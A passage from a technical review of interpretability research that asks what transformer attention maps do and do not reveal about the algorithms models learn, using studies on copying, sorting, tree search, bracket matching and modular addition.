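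This is good evidence that multiplication can be done with local steps. It is weaker evidence about why transformers fail on ordinary strings of digits, where Wei accepts that the dependency is real. The grid also makes the task considerably easier because it already contains every product of two bits. The first-layer heads in Bai and colleagues' model have to learn to bring the right pairs together. Wei's network also learns from the correct next state at every step, whereas ordinary training provides only the final answer.

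The two studies differ partly over what counts as long-range. On Wei's grid, information still travels a long way, but over many steps, and longer numbers take more steps. A two-layer transformer has only two attention steps for each output token, so some of its heads have to attend to distant positions. We should expect long-range attention in its maps even if multiplication can be done locally.

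Distance alone doesn't seem to stop ordinary training, either. The model learned $c_7$ almost immediately, although it is the last answer digit and the furthest from the question. The digits it never learned are in the middle, where many products affect the result. That fits the parity models of Baherwani and colleagues, which had the most trouble when an output depended on about half of the input bits.

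## What do the maps show when the source must be found by its content?

In fixed-format addition, every digit has a known position, so a head can learn to read a particular column. When the task is to continue a repeated phrase, sort a list or follow a path through a tree, the position of the right source changes from one input to the next, so the model has to find a token by what it is or what is next to it. An earlier layer often has to add information to the positions before a head can search them.

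### An induction head, row by row

In the string A B C A, B followed the earlier A, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues described how an induction head can make this guess, and Muşat's model reused this mechanism. The table shows ideal maps for the mechanism's two heads, with dashes for positions that the causal mask hides.

| Target position | Token there | First head's weights on positions 0 to 3 | What the first head stores there | Second head's weights on positions 0 to 3 |
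|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1, –, –, – | nothing useful | 1, –, –, – |
| 1 | B | 1, 0, –, – | A came before | 1, 0, –, – |
| 2 | C | 0, 1, 0, – | B came before | 1, 0, 0, – |
| 3 | A | 0, 0, 1, 0 | C came before | 0, 1, 0, 0 |

The first head always reads from the previous position, regardless of the tokens, so only the second head searches by content. At the last A, the second head attends to position 1, the only position where the first head stored an A, and copies the B from there. The earlier rows have no match, and the table is based on the assumption that the head then uses the first position as an attention sink.

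The second head's bright cell is on B, although the search was for an A. As with the offset diagonals earlier, a longer string such as A B C D A would show that the head isn't just reading from a fixed distance. A one-layer model can't search this way, because position 1 would hold only B and its own place in the sequence, not the A before it.

*What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?* (2024) includes attention maps from a trained two-layer model that must complete A=1B=2A= with a 1. In the first layer, the final equals sign attends to the A just before it, which is the symbol the model must look up. The map doesn't show whether the second layer then uses the copied A for its search.

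Induction heads have trouble when the same context occurs more than once. In A B A C A, both B and C follow an earlier A, so the second head would split its weight between them.

### Copying with two routes at once

Repeated contexts are a serious problem when a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. Suppose the input is 0 1 1 0 1 0 and the model has already written 0 1 1 0 1. The last two digits it wrote, 0 1, occur twice in the input, followed by a 1 the first time and a 0 the second. A head that matches two digits can't distinguish the two places. Matching three digits would give the right answer here, but if a string repeats a block over and over, no short context is unique.

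The alternative is to find the digit by its position. This is difficult because the distance to the digit depends on the length of the string. With three separator tokens between the input and the copy, the next digit to copy is 12 places back in a 10-digit string and 102 places back in a 100-digit string. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, prove that no one-layer transformer can copy every binary string of up to five digits if its position encoding depends only on relative distance. They also prove that two layers are enough with rotary position embedding (RoPE), the encoding in most current language models. Such a model can therefore copy by position, but it may not learn to do so in training.

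To see what training does find, they trained a small RoPE model, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second, on strings of 1 to 100 digits. They then printed its attention maps for a 100-digit string that it had copied incorrectly.

- In the first layer, many positions attend to the separator tokens. Wen and colleagues think the model uses these as fixed landmarks for working out how far along the string it is.
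- The first layer also has diagonals, where each position attends a fixed distance back. They take these as a sign of matching local context, as in an induction head.
- The head in the last layer attends to the correct diagonal, but at regular intervals it also puts large weights on wrong tokens nearby.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes the two routes. The last map is good evidence that the model hasn't learned a clean position-based rule, but the roles of the first-layer patterns are less certain. Attention to separators could be an attention sink. A diagonal at a fixed distance is a positional pattern, and it becomes part of a content search only if a later head uses the information it collects. Removing each pattern separately would test its role better than looking at the maps.

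The behavioural evidence supports the mixture. Models trained on random strings in which both digits were equally likely copied such strings perfectly, but did poorly when one digit was much more common, which makes repeats more frequent. Wen and colleagues also tested three large language models on 1,000-token strings made by repeating a short block and then flipping some of the tokens. The models failed more often when the flips left more of the repetition intact.

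Stray attention doesn't always cause an error. In a repetitive string, the token one block away from the correct source is usually the same digit, so the head can read the wrong position and still copy the right value. Stray attention causes an error only where a flip has made the two blocks differ. We would therefore need to compare the stray weights with the exact positions where the model makes mistakes.

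All the standard position encodings that Wen and colleagues tried failed on strings longer than those in training, even after training on the unbalanced strings had made the models almost perfect up to 100 digits. They saw similar attention patterns in a longer string that the model failed to copy. They argue that this happens because the position-based part of the mixture works only for lengths the model has seen, while the content-based part fails on repeats. But the same patterns appear in a failure within the training range, so the maps alone can't explain why longer strings are so much harder.

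Changing the encoding gave stronger evidence that locating the source by position was a large part of the difficulty. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column number, starting a new row at every line break. A digit and its copy then have the same column number, however long the string is. One-layer models with this encoding, trained on strings of up to 100 digits, copied strings more than 1,000 times longer without errors. This result doesn't show what each head in the failing models was doing.

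### Sorting in one stage or two

Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar positions in another way, by giving the items in each list random labels in ascending order. The model had to output each item with its label. Each item had a shape, a colour and a texture. The models were trained on lists of 5 to 25 items, and the table shows the average share of item features they predicted correctly on lists of 26 to 50.

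| Task | Layers and heads | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | one layer, one head | 99.0% |
| Reverse | one layer, one head | 99.8% |
| Sort by shape, then colour, then texture | one layer, one head | 76.5% |
| The same sort | one layer, two heads | 91.0% |
| The same sort | two layers, one head each | 99.6% |
| Group by shape, keeping the input order | two layers, one head each | 98.4% |

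One layer is probably enough for copying and reversing because the head can search for the next higher or lower label. For sorting, the attention maps of the two-layer models suggest two stages. The first head spreads its weight over the remaining items with the same shape as the current one, and the second attends almost entirely to the next item to output. The pattern is easy to see only because Li and McClelland rearranged the input items into their output order before plotting. The grouping models had similar maps.

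The maps show that this pattern is consistent across lists and random seeds, but not that the second stage needs the first. A related test by Li and McClelland gives reason for caution about that dependence. They trained other two-layer models on six tasks at once, with a token naming the current task. In the best model, they restricted attention so that the first layer could attend only to the task token and the second only to the next output item. The model still sorted and grouped largely as before, so it had little need to compare items of the same shape in its first layer.

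A simpler sorting task shows how much can depend on the starting weights. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models with one head per layer to sort 16 different whole numbers. The models had no position encoding, so they had to find each source by its content. Each source was the smallest number larger than the one they had just written.

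When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from their trained models, some still sorted every list correctly and others sorted almost none. The researchers call the first kind single-stage and the second kind, which needs both layers, two-stage. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26% of the models were two-stage. Raising the second layer's starting scale to 0.013 made all the models two-stage, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead made them all single-stage.

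Single-stage and two-stage models also have different attention maps. In a single-stage model, the first head gives a weight above 0.04 to about 3.6 numbers on average, and the correct number usually gets the most. The model's answer is right even when another number gets more weight, so the MLPs probably choose among the candidates. In a two-stage model, each head gives that much weight to only about 1.5 numbers. When the gaps between numbers are typical, the second head gives its largest weight to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first head.

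The first head may help the second even when it attends to a number that is too high. Gatmiry and colleagues made the first head attend to a chosen number while the current number was 250. The second head's largest weight usually fell between 250 and the chosen number. It moved up as they raised that number, then levelled off at about 300. The number the first head attends to seems to act as a rough upper limit for the second head's search. The ordinary maps couldn't have shown this, because in them attention to a number that is too high looks like a mistake.

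The two-stage models also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while the single-stage models didn't. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers, and single-stage models can't sort even a short list of consecutive numbers. But more layers aren't always better, since the single-stage models did better with longer lists on the related task of finding the smallest number.

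### Climbing a tree from the goal

Finding a path takes several searches in a row, whereas each sorting step takes only one. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find the path from the root of a tree to a chosen goal node. The model has six layers with one head each and about 1.2 million parameters. Its input lists the edges of a 16-node tree, each written as a parent node followed by its child, and then gives the goal and the root. The model found the full path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

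The model works backwards from the goal, which makes sense because a node may have two children but only one parent. Suppose the edges are 3 9, 7 3, 9 5 and 3 2, the root is 7 and the goal is 5. The table follows the map's row for the last position, where the model has to output the next node, 3.

| Layer | Position that the last position reads | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the goal, 5 | 5 |
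| 2 | the child 5 in the edge 9 5 | its parent, 9 |
| 3 | the child 9 in the edge 3 9 | its parent, 3 |
| 4 | the child 3 in the edge 7 3 | its parent, 7 |

This works because the first layer also copies each parent into its child's position. A later head can then match the child and copy the parent stored there. An induction head instead matches the stored token and copies the position's own token. By layer 4 in the example, the model has traced the whole path to the root, so it can output the 3.

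The heads put nearly all their weight on one position at a time, so Brinkmann and colleagues could read the sequence of steps directly from the maps. Identifying what the heads copied required other evidence. After the first layer, a linear probe could identify the whole edge from the child's position with an F1 score of 1.00, the maximum for this measure of accuracy. Before that layer, the score was only 0.11.

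They then tested the claim that each layer climbs one edge. If the head in layer 3 delivers only the node two edges above the goal, replacing its output with the output from another tree that has the same node there should not hurt performance. These replacements preserved almost all of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges, the most that the five layers after the first can climb.

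For longer paths, the model uses other positions as working memory. These register positions hold commas, or tokens whose information the model has already copied elsewhere. Heads at these positions climb the tree from other nodes in parallel, before the model has read the goal. If the last position has climbed from the goal to node B, and a register position holds the path from B up to A, the last position can read the register and join the two paths.

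In the last position's row, this would appear as attention to a comma, which we might dismiss as an attention sink. Probes recovered the partial paths from the register positions with an F1 score of 0.93. But Brinkmann and colleagues had used the attention maps to decide which path each register should contain, so the probes supported their reading of the maps but were not independent of it. A better test was to replace the registers' contents with those from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little effect at five, but it substantially hurt performance on longer paths.

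The registers don't fully explain the model's predictions on long paths, where the heads in the last two layers also contribute a heuristic prediction of the next node. Their maps are almost the reverse of what we would expect, because they attend to the child in every edge except those that start at the current node. For each edge they attend to, their OV circuits lower the score of the child and raise the score of the parent. These effects roughly cancel for most nodes, but dead ends have no children, so their scores are only lowered. Children of the current node avoid the reduction, and those with children of their own still get the increase. The child positions that receive no attention therefore show the candidates for the next node, and we need the OV circuits to understand why.

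These results come from one model. It was trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only lists ordered from the bottom of the tree upwards.

### Keeping positions and tokens apart

In the tree, the model searches for a node's name. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, published in the journal *PLOS ONE*, studied a model that searches for a token's role. Its prompt defines some symbols and gives an example of a rule:

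- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink

The model must work out what A S B gives. In the example, S outputs the second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer is blue red blue. Every episode has new definitions, so the model can't memorise what S does.

The model has an encoder, where every position in the prompt can read every other, and a decoder, which reads from the encoder and writes the answer. Each has two layers of eight heads. Tang and colleagues traced the first word of the answer through several heads.

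| What reads | What it reads | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The first pink in the example rule | D and S on the left-hand side | D stands third there |
| B in its definition | B in the question | B stands third there |
| Blue | B in its definition | Blue belongs to the third place in the question |
| The start of the answer | The first pink in the example rule | The next word must come from the third place |
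| The start of the answer | Blue | Blue is the word to output |

The last two steps use different decoder heads. The second, the output head, matches "third" with "third" and then copies "blue". Position and colour are separate pieces of information, so the same routing works for any colours.

For the first three words of the answer, the output head puts its largest weight more than 90% of the time on the word the model outputs next. But the map would look the same if the head found the colour in some other way, so Tang and colleagues examined the keys of the colour words. The keys formed clusters according to the words' position in the question. Removing the heads that supplied this positional information, along with others that did similar work, broke up the clusters.

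They also used the circuit to steer the model by swapping the position information of the two symbols in the question while leaving the output head's queries unchanged. As predicted, the head attended to blue when it would otherwise have attended to red. Shuffling the positions at random didn't produce this consistent change.

The answers changed less than the map did. The model still gave the original correct answer in 76% of cases, down from 94%. At least two other heads contribute to the output, and removing any single head makes little difference. The steering test shows that position information controls where the output head attends, but that head's map shows only part of what determines the answer.

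Tang and colleagues found a similar circuit in a second model with more layers and fewer heads. Separating positions from tokens lets the first model handle new colours and rules, but not a function symbol in an unexpected place. When they moved the symbol to the front, writing S A B instead of A S B, the model's performance fell to chance.

### Reading back intermediate results

A model can also store intermediate results in the text it writes. Liang and Pan took their repeated multiplication task from a 2024 study by Cabannes and colleagues, who had identified "iteration heads" that read such results back. With the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the model multiplies 3 by 4 and adds 1 to get 13. It then multiplies 13 by 7 and adds 1 to get 92, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 50. After writing 13, the model needs only that result and the next input, 7. We expect a correct map to show attention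 moving forward by one input with each new result.

Liang and Pan's own model has six continuous vectors in place of written steps. The marker before the answer attends strongly to the last input, the 7. To get 42, the model also needs the 13, which never appears as a token that a head could visibly attend to.

They applied the model's own output layer to the vectors at the six positions to decode the missing result. The correct intermediate value had an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, depending on the position. To check that the marker used this value, they blocked the marker from reading any of the six positions or the tokens that enclose them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Unblocking just one of the first four positions restored most of the accuracy.

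The researchers confirmed the last input's direct route with a different test. When they gave the model a wrong last input, replacing the six continuous vectors with those from a correct run never repaired the answer, but replacing the marker's vector after the second layer always did.

With four or more steps, the marker still attends to the last input, but usually only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two, can be decoded from the six positions. The attention to the last input therefore looks much the same whether the model keeps every intermediate result or only the latest.

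Liang and Pan think the model can do this because division by 50 often discards information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, so many different sequences of earlier steps lead to the same result. When the divisor is a prime such as 41, multiplying by any of the inputs keeps all the possible values distinct. Accuracy dropped sharply with a prime divisor, and on longer problems even the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded.

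## Can a model solve the task with a map that does not show the algorithm?

Yes. For example, a model can count brackets with a head that attends equally to every position. Suppose a string contains one type of bracket and the model needs its depth, the number of brackets still open. Each opening bracket has a value of +1 and each closing bracket −1. For the string `(()(` the values are 1, 1, −1 and 1, so the head outputs their average, 0.5. Multiplying by the length, 4, gives the correct depth of 2.

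Every weight in the last row of this map is 0.25. We couldn't tell from the map which brackets match, or even that the model is counting, because it doesn't show the values or the multiplication that the model uses to count.

The model also needs the length, because `(` and `((` both have an average of 1. A start marker at the front of the string provides it by putting a 1 in a separate entry of the vector, without changing the bracket count. With five positions, the head now outputs 2/5 for the count and 1/5 for the marker, and dividing the first by the second gives the depth, 2. This trick comes from a proof in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which is separate from the 2026 copying study by Wen, Zhang and colleagues. "Myopic" methods examine one part of a model at a time, such as a single attention map.

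### Brackets of several types

If there are both round and curly brackets, depth alone doesn't determine which closing bracket can come next. After `{()`, it has to be `}`, because `{` is the most recent bracket still open. Strings in which every bracket closes in the right order form a Dyck language.

A programmer would usually check such a string with a stack. The program adds each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes it when its partner arrives, so the top is always the most recent bracket still open. The obvious correct-source set pairs each target with that bracket, so we would expect a map with one bright cell per row. Wen and colleagues call this pattern stack-like. Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported it in trained models in 2020, and a 2021 construction by Yao and colleagues seemed to support it.

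Uniform attention can also solve this version if the first layer has already computed the depth at each bracket. The second layer then gives each combination of bracket type and depth its own direction in the residual stream. An opening bracket adds its direction, and the matching closing bracket subtracts it. The table shows the string `{({}`.

| Token | Depth after it | What its value contributes |
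|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0 | nothing |
| `{` | 1 | + curly at level 1 |
| `(` | 2 | + round at level 2 |
| `{` | 3 | + curly at level 3 |
| `}` | 2 | − curly at level 3 |

The last two contributions cancel, which leaves "curly at level 1" and "round at level 2". The current depth is 2, so the MLP looks up level 2, which shows that the next closing bracket must be round. In the last row of the map, the correct source `(` has a weight of 0.2, the same as every other position. The APM is therefore exactly at chance, although the model makes no mistakes.

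### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues worked out what the second layer must do for perfect predictions at any length. They assumed a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket, let $t$ and $t'$ be its vectors for any two closing brackets that act as targets, and let $M$ be the second layer's $W_Q^\top W_K$. The balance condition is

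$$(t - t')^\top M\,(o - c) = 0$$

In words, an opening bracket's attention score exceeds its partner's by the same amount whichever closing bracket is doing the reading.

The softmax turns this constant difference into a constant ratio between the two weights, so the right values make the pair cancel. If an opening bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, the partner needs a value twice as large in the opposite direction. With weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 3 and −6, the pair contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Only brackets still open then affect the output.

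The condition compares each bracket only with its own partner. It doesn't determine how the head divides its weight between different pairs, or whether the last open bracket gets more than the rest. Under uniform attention all the scores are equal, so the difference is zero for every pair and the condition holds. As a corollary, Wen and colleagues show that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers and no position encoding can generate Dyck strings of any length and bounded depth. The construction needs a six-layer MLP after the second attention step, although they think a smaller one would probably be enough.

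### Why the pairs have to cancel

The proof that balance is necessary works by inserting brackets. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has at least one bracket open, and insert $\beta$ copies of a matched pair. The correct next closing bracket stays the same. Apart from a scale factor, the second layer's attention output is now

$$v + \beta u$$

where $v$ comes from the original string and $u$ is what each pair adds. A normalisation step then rescales this vector to a length of 1.

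If $u$ isn't zero, it eventually swamps $v$. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and each pair leaves a remainder of length 0.01. After 10,000 pairs, the remainders add up to length 100. The rescaled vector then points almost exactly along $u$, which has no information about which bracket is still open. Two strings that differ only in the type of their last open bracket would get nearly the same prediction, even though the correct predictions differ. Perfect predictions at every length therefore require $u = 0$. The balance condition follows, as long as no bracket has a value that the normalisation step removes.

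Real models train on strings of limited length and never reach a perfect loss. For such models, Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version in which the remainder from one pair, relative to the effect of a short string, can be at most a constant divided by the training length $N$. A model trained on longer strings therefore has to balance its pairs more exactly.

However, this version requires an extremely low loss, because the average must be low enough to rule out a large error on even the rarest string. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and equal chances of opening and closing, the shortest length the theorem covers is 33, where the loss must be below about $10^{-39}$. No ordinary training run gets near that, so we need experiments to find out what trained models do.

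### What training produces

Wen and colleagues trained models with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and depths of up to 4. They tested the models on predicting a closing bracket from everything before it. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer maps were mostly not stack-like. The maps also changed with the random seed and the position encoding.

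To compare two maps, Wen and colleagues summed the squared differences between corresponding cells. They averaged this variation over 40 seeds, using a string with four nested pairs of one type followed by four nested pairs of the other.

| Maps compared | Mean variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Random maps | 2.85 |
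| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |

Two ordinary models that solve the same task thus have maps that differ almost as much as random ones. Maps can differ even more than that, because random maps spread their weight. If one head puts all its weight on the current position and another puts all of it on the first, every row after the first adds 2 to the variation. When Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with strings that could end with brackets still open, the variation rose to 11.92 with position encoding and 14.51 without. Some models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the start.

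The low figure for models with a minimal first layer matters because the theorem is about these models. It allows a huge range of attention maps, but models trained from different seeds learned similar ones. The maps did change with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded type and depth, and most were still not stack-like. Wen and colleagues suggest that restricting the first layer narrows the range of solutions that training finds. If so, much of the variation in ordinary models may come from differences in the first layer's output.

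In further tests with a slightly different architecture, the first layer's maps varied by only 0.05 to 0.23, the second layer's by 5 to 9, and the third layer's by 24 to 26. Random maps varied by 3.33. In the three-layer models, first-layer attention was close to uniform. We would expect this if the first layer computes depth by averaging, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

A map with a clear pattern can also be uninformative. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to output each bracket string unchanged, which it did with over 90% accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. The model didn't need to match brackets, because the residual stream at each position already held the token to be copied, but we might mistake the attention pattern for part of a bracket-matching algorithm.

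### Balance and longer strings

The balance condition still helps predict whether a model will work on longer strings. Wen and colleagues tested models with a minimal first layer on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. After ordinary training, accuracy was far from perfect, and it tended to be lower in models whose pairs cancelled less well.

They then added a penalty to the training loss. It grew with the difference between the model's predictions for each string and its predictions for the same string with a few nested pairs in front. Models trained with this penalty had better-balanced pairs and were more accurate on long strings.

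This doesn't prove that better balance caused the improvement. The penalty acts on the model's predictions and directly trains the model to ignore brackets that have already closed, which is much of what a long string requires. On strings that could end with brackets still open, the penalty again improved both balance and accuracy, but after ordinary training, models with better balance were no longer more accurate.

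### What the theorem implies

The theorem shows that perfect accuracy on bracket strings doesn't require a stack-like map. If the pattern is missing, we can't conclude that the model has failed to learn which bracket is open. Larger models can also contain these solutions, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged.

The theorem describes which solutions exist, but training may be much more likely to produce some of them than others. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that trained models will have flat maps, or that a stack-like map is misleading. Wen and colleagues accept that interpretable patterns can emerge, and that researchers can still work out a particular model's full circuit by studying its parts together.

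The theorem also depends on where the model applies normalisation. Wen and colleagues' model normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. With uniform attention, an open bracket's share of that output shrinks as the string grows, and the normalisation restores it. If the model instead adds the residual stream first and normalises the total, the bracket's contribution becomes negligible next to the current token's in long strings. Pairs still have to cancel in such a model, but cancelling no longer guarantees perfect predictions at every length. In the experiments, which used strings of limited length, the attention maps of these models were just as hard to interpret.

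Inspecting a single weight matrix instead of a map has similar limits. Wen and colleagues prove that we can closely approximate any given smaller transformer by setting some of the weights in a large random transformer to zero. We can do this for two smaller transformers that compute different functions and keep any chosen matrix identical in both pruned versions, so we can't tell from that matrix which function the model computes. This result also shows only what is possible, since people don't train transformers by deleting weights from a random one.

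### Two ways to add on a circle

With brackets, a flat map can hide where the important information came from. In modular addition, the answer depends on both numbers, so we already know the sources but not what the model does with them.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. The models usually learned to place the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock:

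$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

The whole number $k$ determines how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. A model typically has several circles with different values of $k$.

On a clock face, 8 + 6 is 2. One way to get this is to add the angles. The 8 is at 240° and the 6 is at 180°, which add up to 420°, or 60° after a full turn, the position of the 2. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues had earlier found it in a similar transformer. Adding angles requires multiplying coordinates, as in $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$.

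The other way is to find the midpoint between the two numbers:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210°. For 1 + 1, which is also 2, it lies at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre but on the same line through it. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line, so the model only has to identify that line. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm. Instead of multiplication, it needs absolute values, which an ordinary MLP can compute easily.

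The Pizza algorithm has trouble when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause errors. Using several circles reduces these errors, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza model, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

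### Why equal weights don't identify the algorithm

A head that puts half its attention on each number produces the average that the Pizza algorithm needs. But a map averaged over inputs could also show equal weights in a Clock model, where attention helps with the multiplication. The softmax makes the weight on one number depend on the score of the other, so the head's output contains products of something computed from $a$ and something computed from $b$. This requires the weights to vary with the input, and averaging can hide that variation.

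Maps for individual inputs are more informative. If the weights are exactly the same for every input, attention can't be multiplying, which counts against the Clock. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in a model whose attention they had fixed to be constant, and the Clock in one with ordinary attention. But constant weights show only that the later layers receive an average, not what those layers do with it. Varying weights don't identify the algorithm either, because a network can run several in parallel.

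Zhong and colleagues therefore relied on two other measurements. One compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in each number's vector. In the Pizza both numbers affect the score in the same way, whereas in the Clock the effect of changing one depends on the other. The second measurement uses the scores that the algorithms give to each possible answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

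In the Pizza algorithm, unlike the Clock, the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. "Distance irrelevance" measures this dependence from 0, where the distance explains all the variation in that score, to 1, where it explains none.

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two responses | 99.37% | 33.36% |
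| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that always averages its inputs will respond to both inputs in nearly the same way, whatever it computes afterward. The model's scores are stronger evidence. When each circle was analyzed separately, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention model's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

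### Are they really different algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of the same method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

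This exact method doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron's activation follows a wave of one frequency around the circle, so it is active for one group of possible answers and inactive for the rest. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other groups, and the correct answer is the one where the groups overlap most.

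A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from the others. With 59 possible answers, the closest wrong answer scores only about 0.6% below the correct one. A few frequencies together are enough. McCracken and colleagues' bound implies that five randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 10% below the correct one. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number they counted in trained networks followed the same pattern.

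The proofs assume that each neuron follows a simple wave. The experiments support this assumption for Clock models, Pizza models and networks without attention, where neurons looked alike after adjustment for frequency.

McCracken and colleagues' account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' measurements because it describes the computation at a more general level, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza still combine the two numbers differently and have weaknesses on different inputs. Whether we count them as one algorithm or two depends on what we want to predict. The shared description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will learn, but to predict errors on near-opposite numbers, we need to know whether the model uses the Pizza. An attention map with equal weights doesn't show the algorithm at either level,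 because it doesn't reveal the frequencies or the groups of answers.

### Uniform attention in a reasoning task

Flat maps also appear when attention could learn another pattern. *Boule or Baguette?* includes a task based on transitive inference (if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C). The symbols form separate chains, and the model has to determine whether one symbol leads to another. The model has one layer and one head, with no position encoding or residual connections.

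One version gives the model only the two symbols, and the other also gives it the rest of the second symbol's chain before it answers. Across 1,000 examples of each version, attention was close to uniform.

The study's conjecture, which the measured maps support, is that this happens because the task is symmetric. Any symbol can appear in any place and is equally likely to belong to a "yes" or a "no" example. Giving one symbol more weight might help with one example but would hurt in another where the same symbol points to the opposite answer. Training tends to increase the margin by which the model gets its hardest examples right, and unequal weights would reduce that margin.

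With uniform attention, the algorithm has to be in the layers that follow. In the two-symbol version, the analysis predicts that each hidden unit favouring "yes" assigns a positive number to every symbol in half of the chains and a negative number to every symbol in the rest. If the numbers are the same size, the unit is active only when both symbols have positive numbers. With many chains, this happens for half of the pairs from the same chain but only a quarter of the pairs from different chains. Adding up many such units gives the answer. The weights of trained models largely fit this description, so we can find the algorithm in them even though the attention map is flat.

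The "no" examples always paired symbols from different chains, so the model only had to recognise whether two symbols were in the same chain. If the task had also included reversed pairs, such as asking whether C leads to A, uniform attention would have failed in the two-symbol version. The average of A and C is the same in either order, so the model would have to give the same answer to "does A lead to C?" and "does C lead to A?"

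### Would other tasks restrict the map more?

Perhaps flat maps work here only because the tasks suit them. Bracket depth is a count, the order of the numbers doesn't matter in addition, and the transitive-inference model only had to group symbols. If a task depends on information from one particular token, the attention pattern should have less freedom to vary. For example, a head with uniform attention and no position information gets the same average from 7 2 9 as from 9 2 7, so it can't help the model reverse a list.

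Position information makes a flat map possible, because each position can write its token in a separate direction for the MLP to look up, as in the bracket construction. But the number of directions needed grows quickly. Two bracket types and four levels need eight, while a list of 16 numbers with 16 possible values needs 256. Each number's share of the attention weight also shrinks as the list grows. We expect training to produce sharper attention in such cases, and it often does, as in Gopalani and Hu's moving-window model and Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model.

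However, needing one particular source doesn't guarantee a sharp map. With several bracket types, the next closing bracket depends on exactly one earlier bracket, but Wen and colleagues' models still learned many different maps. Sorting also needs a single source at each step, but some of Gatmiry and colleagues' models output the right number even when another number had more attention weight. How much the map can vary depends on how well the layers after attention can separate a mixture.

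In a one-layer model, the target position must give some weight to each source the answer depends on, unless that source's information is already at the target. This is the only strict requirement, and a flat map always meets it.

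## Can attention fall on the right position without carrying the information?

It can, because how much the target receives from a source depends on both the attention weight and the vector that the head copies. If that vector has a very small norm, the head can put most of its weight on the correct source and still move almost nothing to the target.

### Weight times value

Let $f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$ be the vector that source $j$ would contribute if it had all the weight. The head's output at target $i$ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight $A_{ij}$.

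Suppose a target has two sources, and the vectors they supply have lengths 0.1 and 5.

| Source | Attention weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Length of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |

The second source contributes more than five times as much as the first, despite having one ninth of the attention weight. Most readers would ignore it on an ordinary attention map because its cell would be faint.

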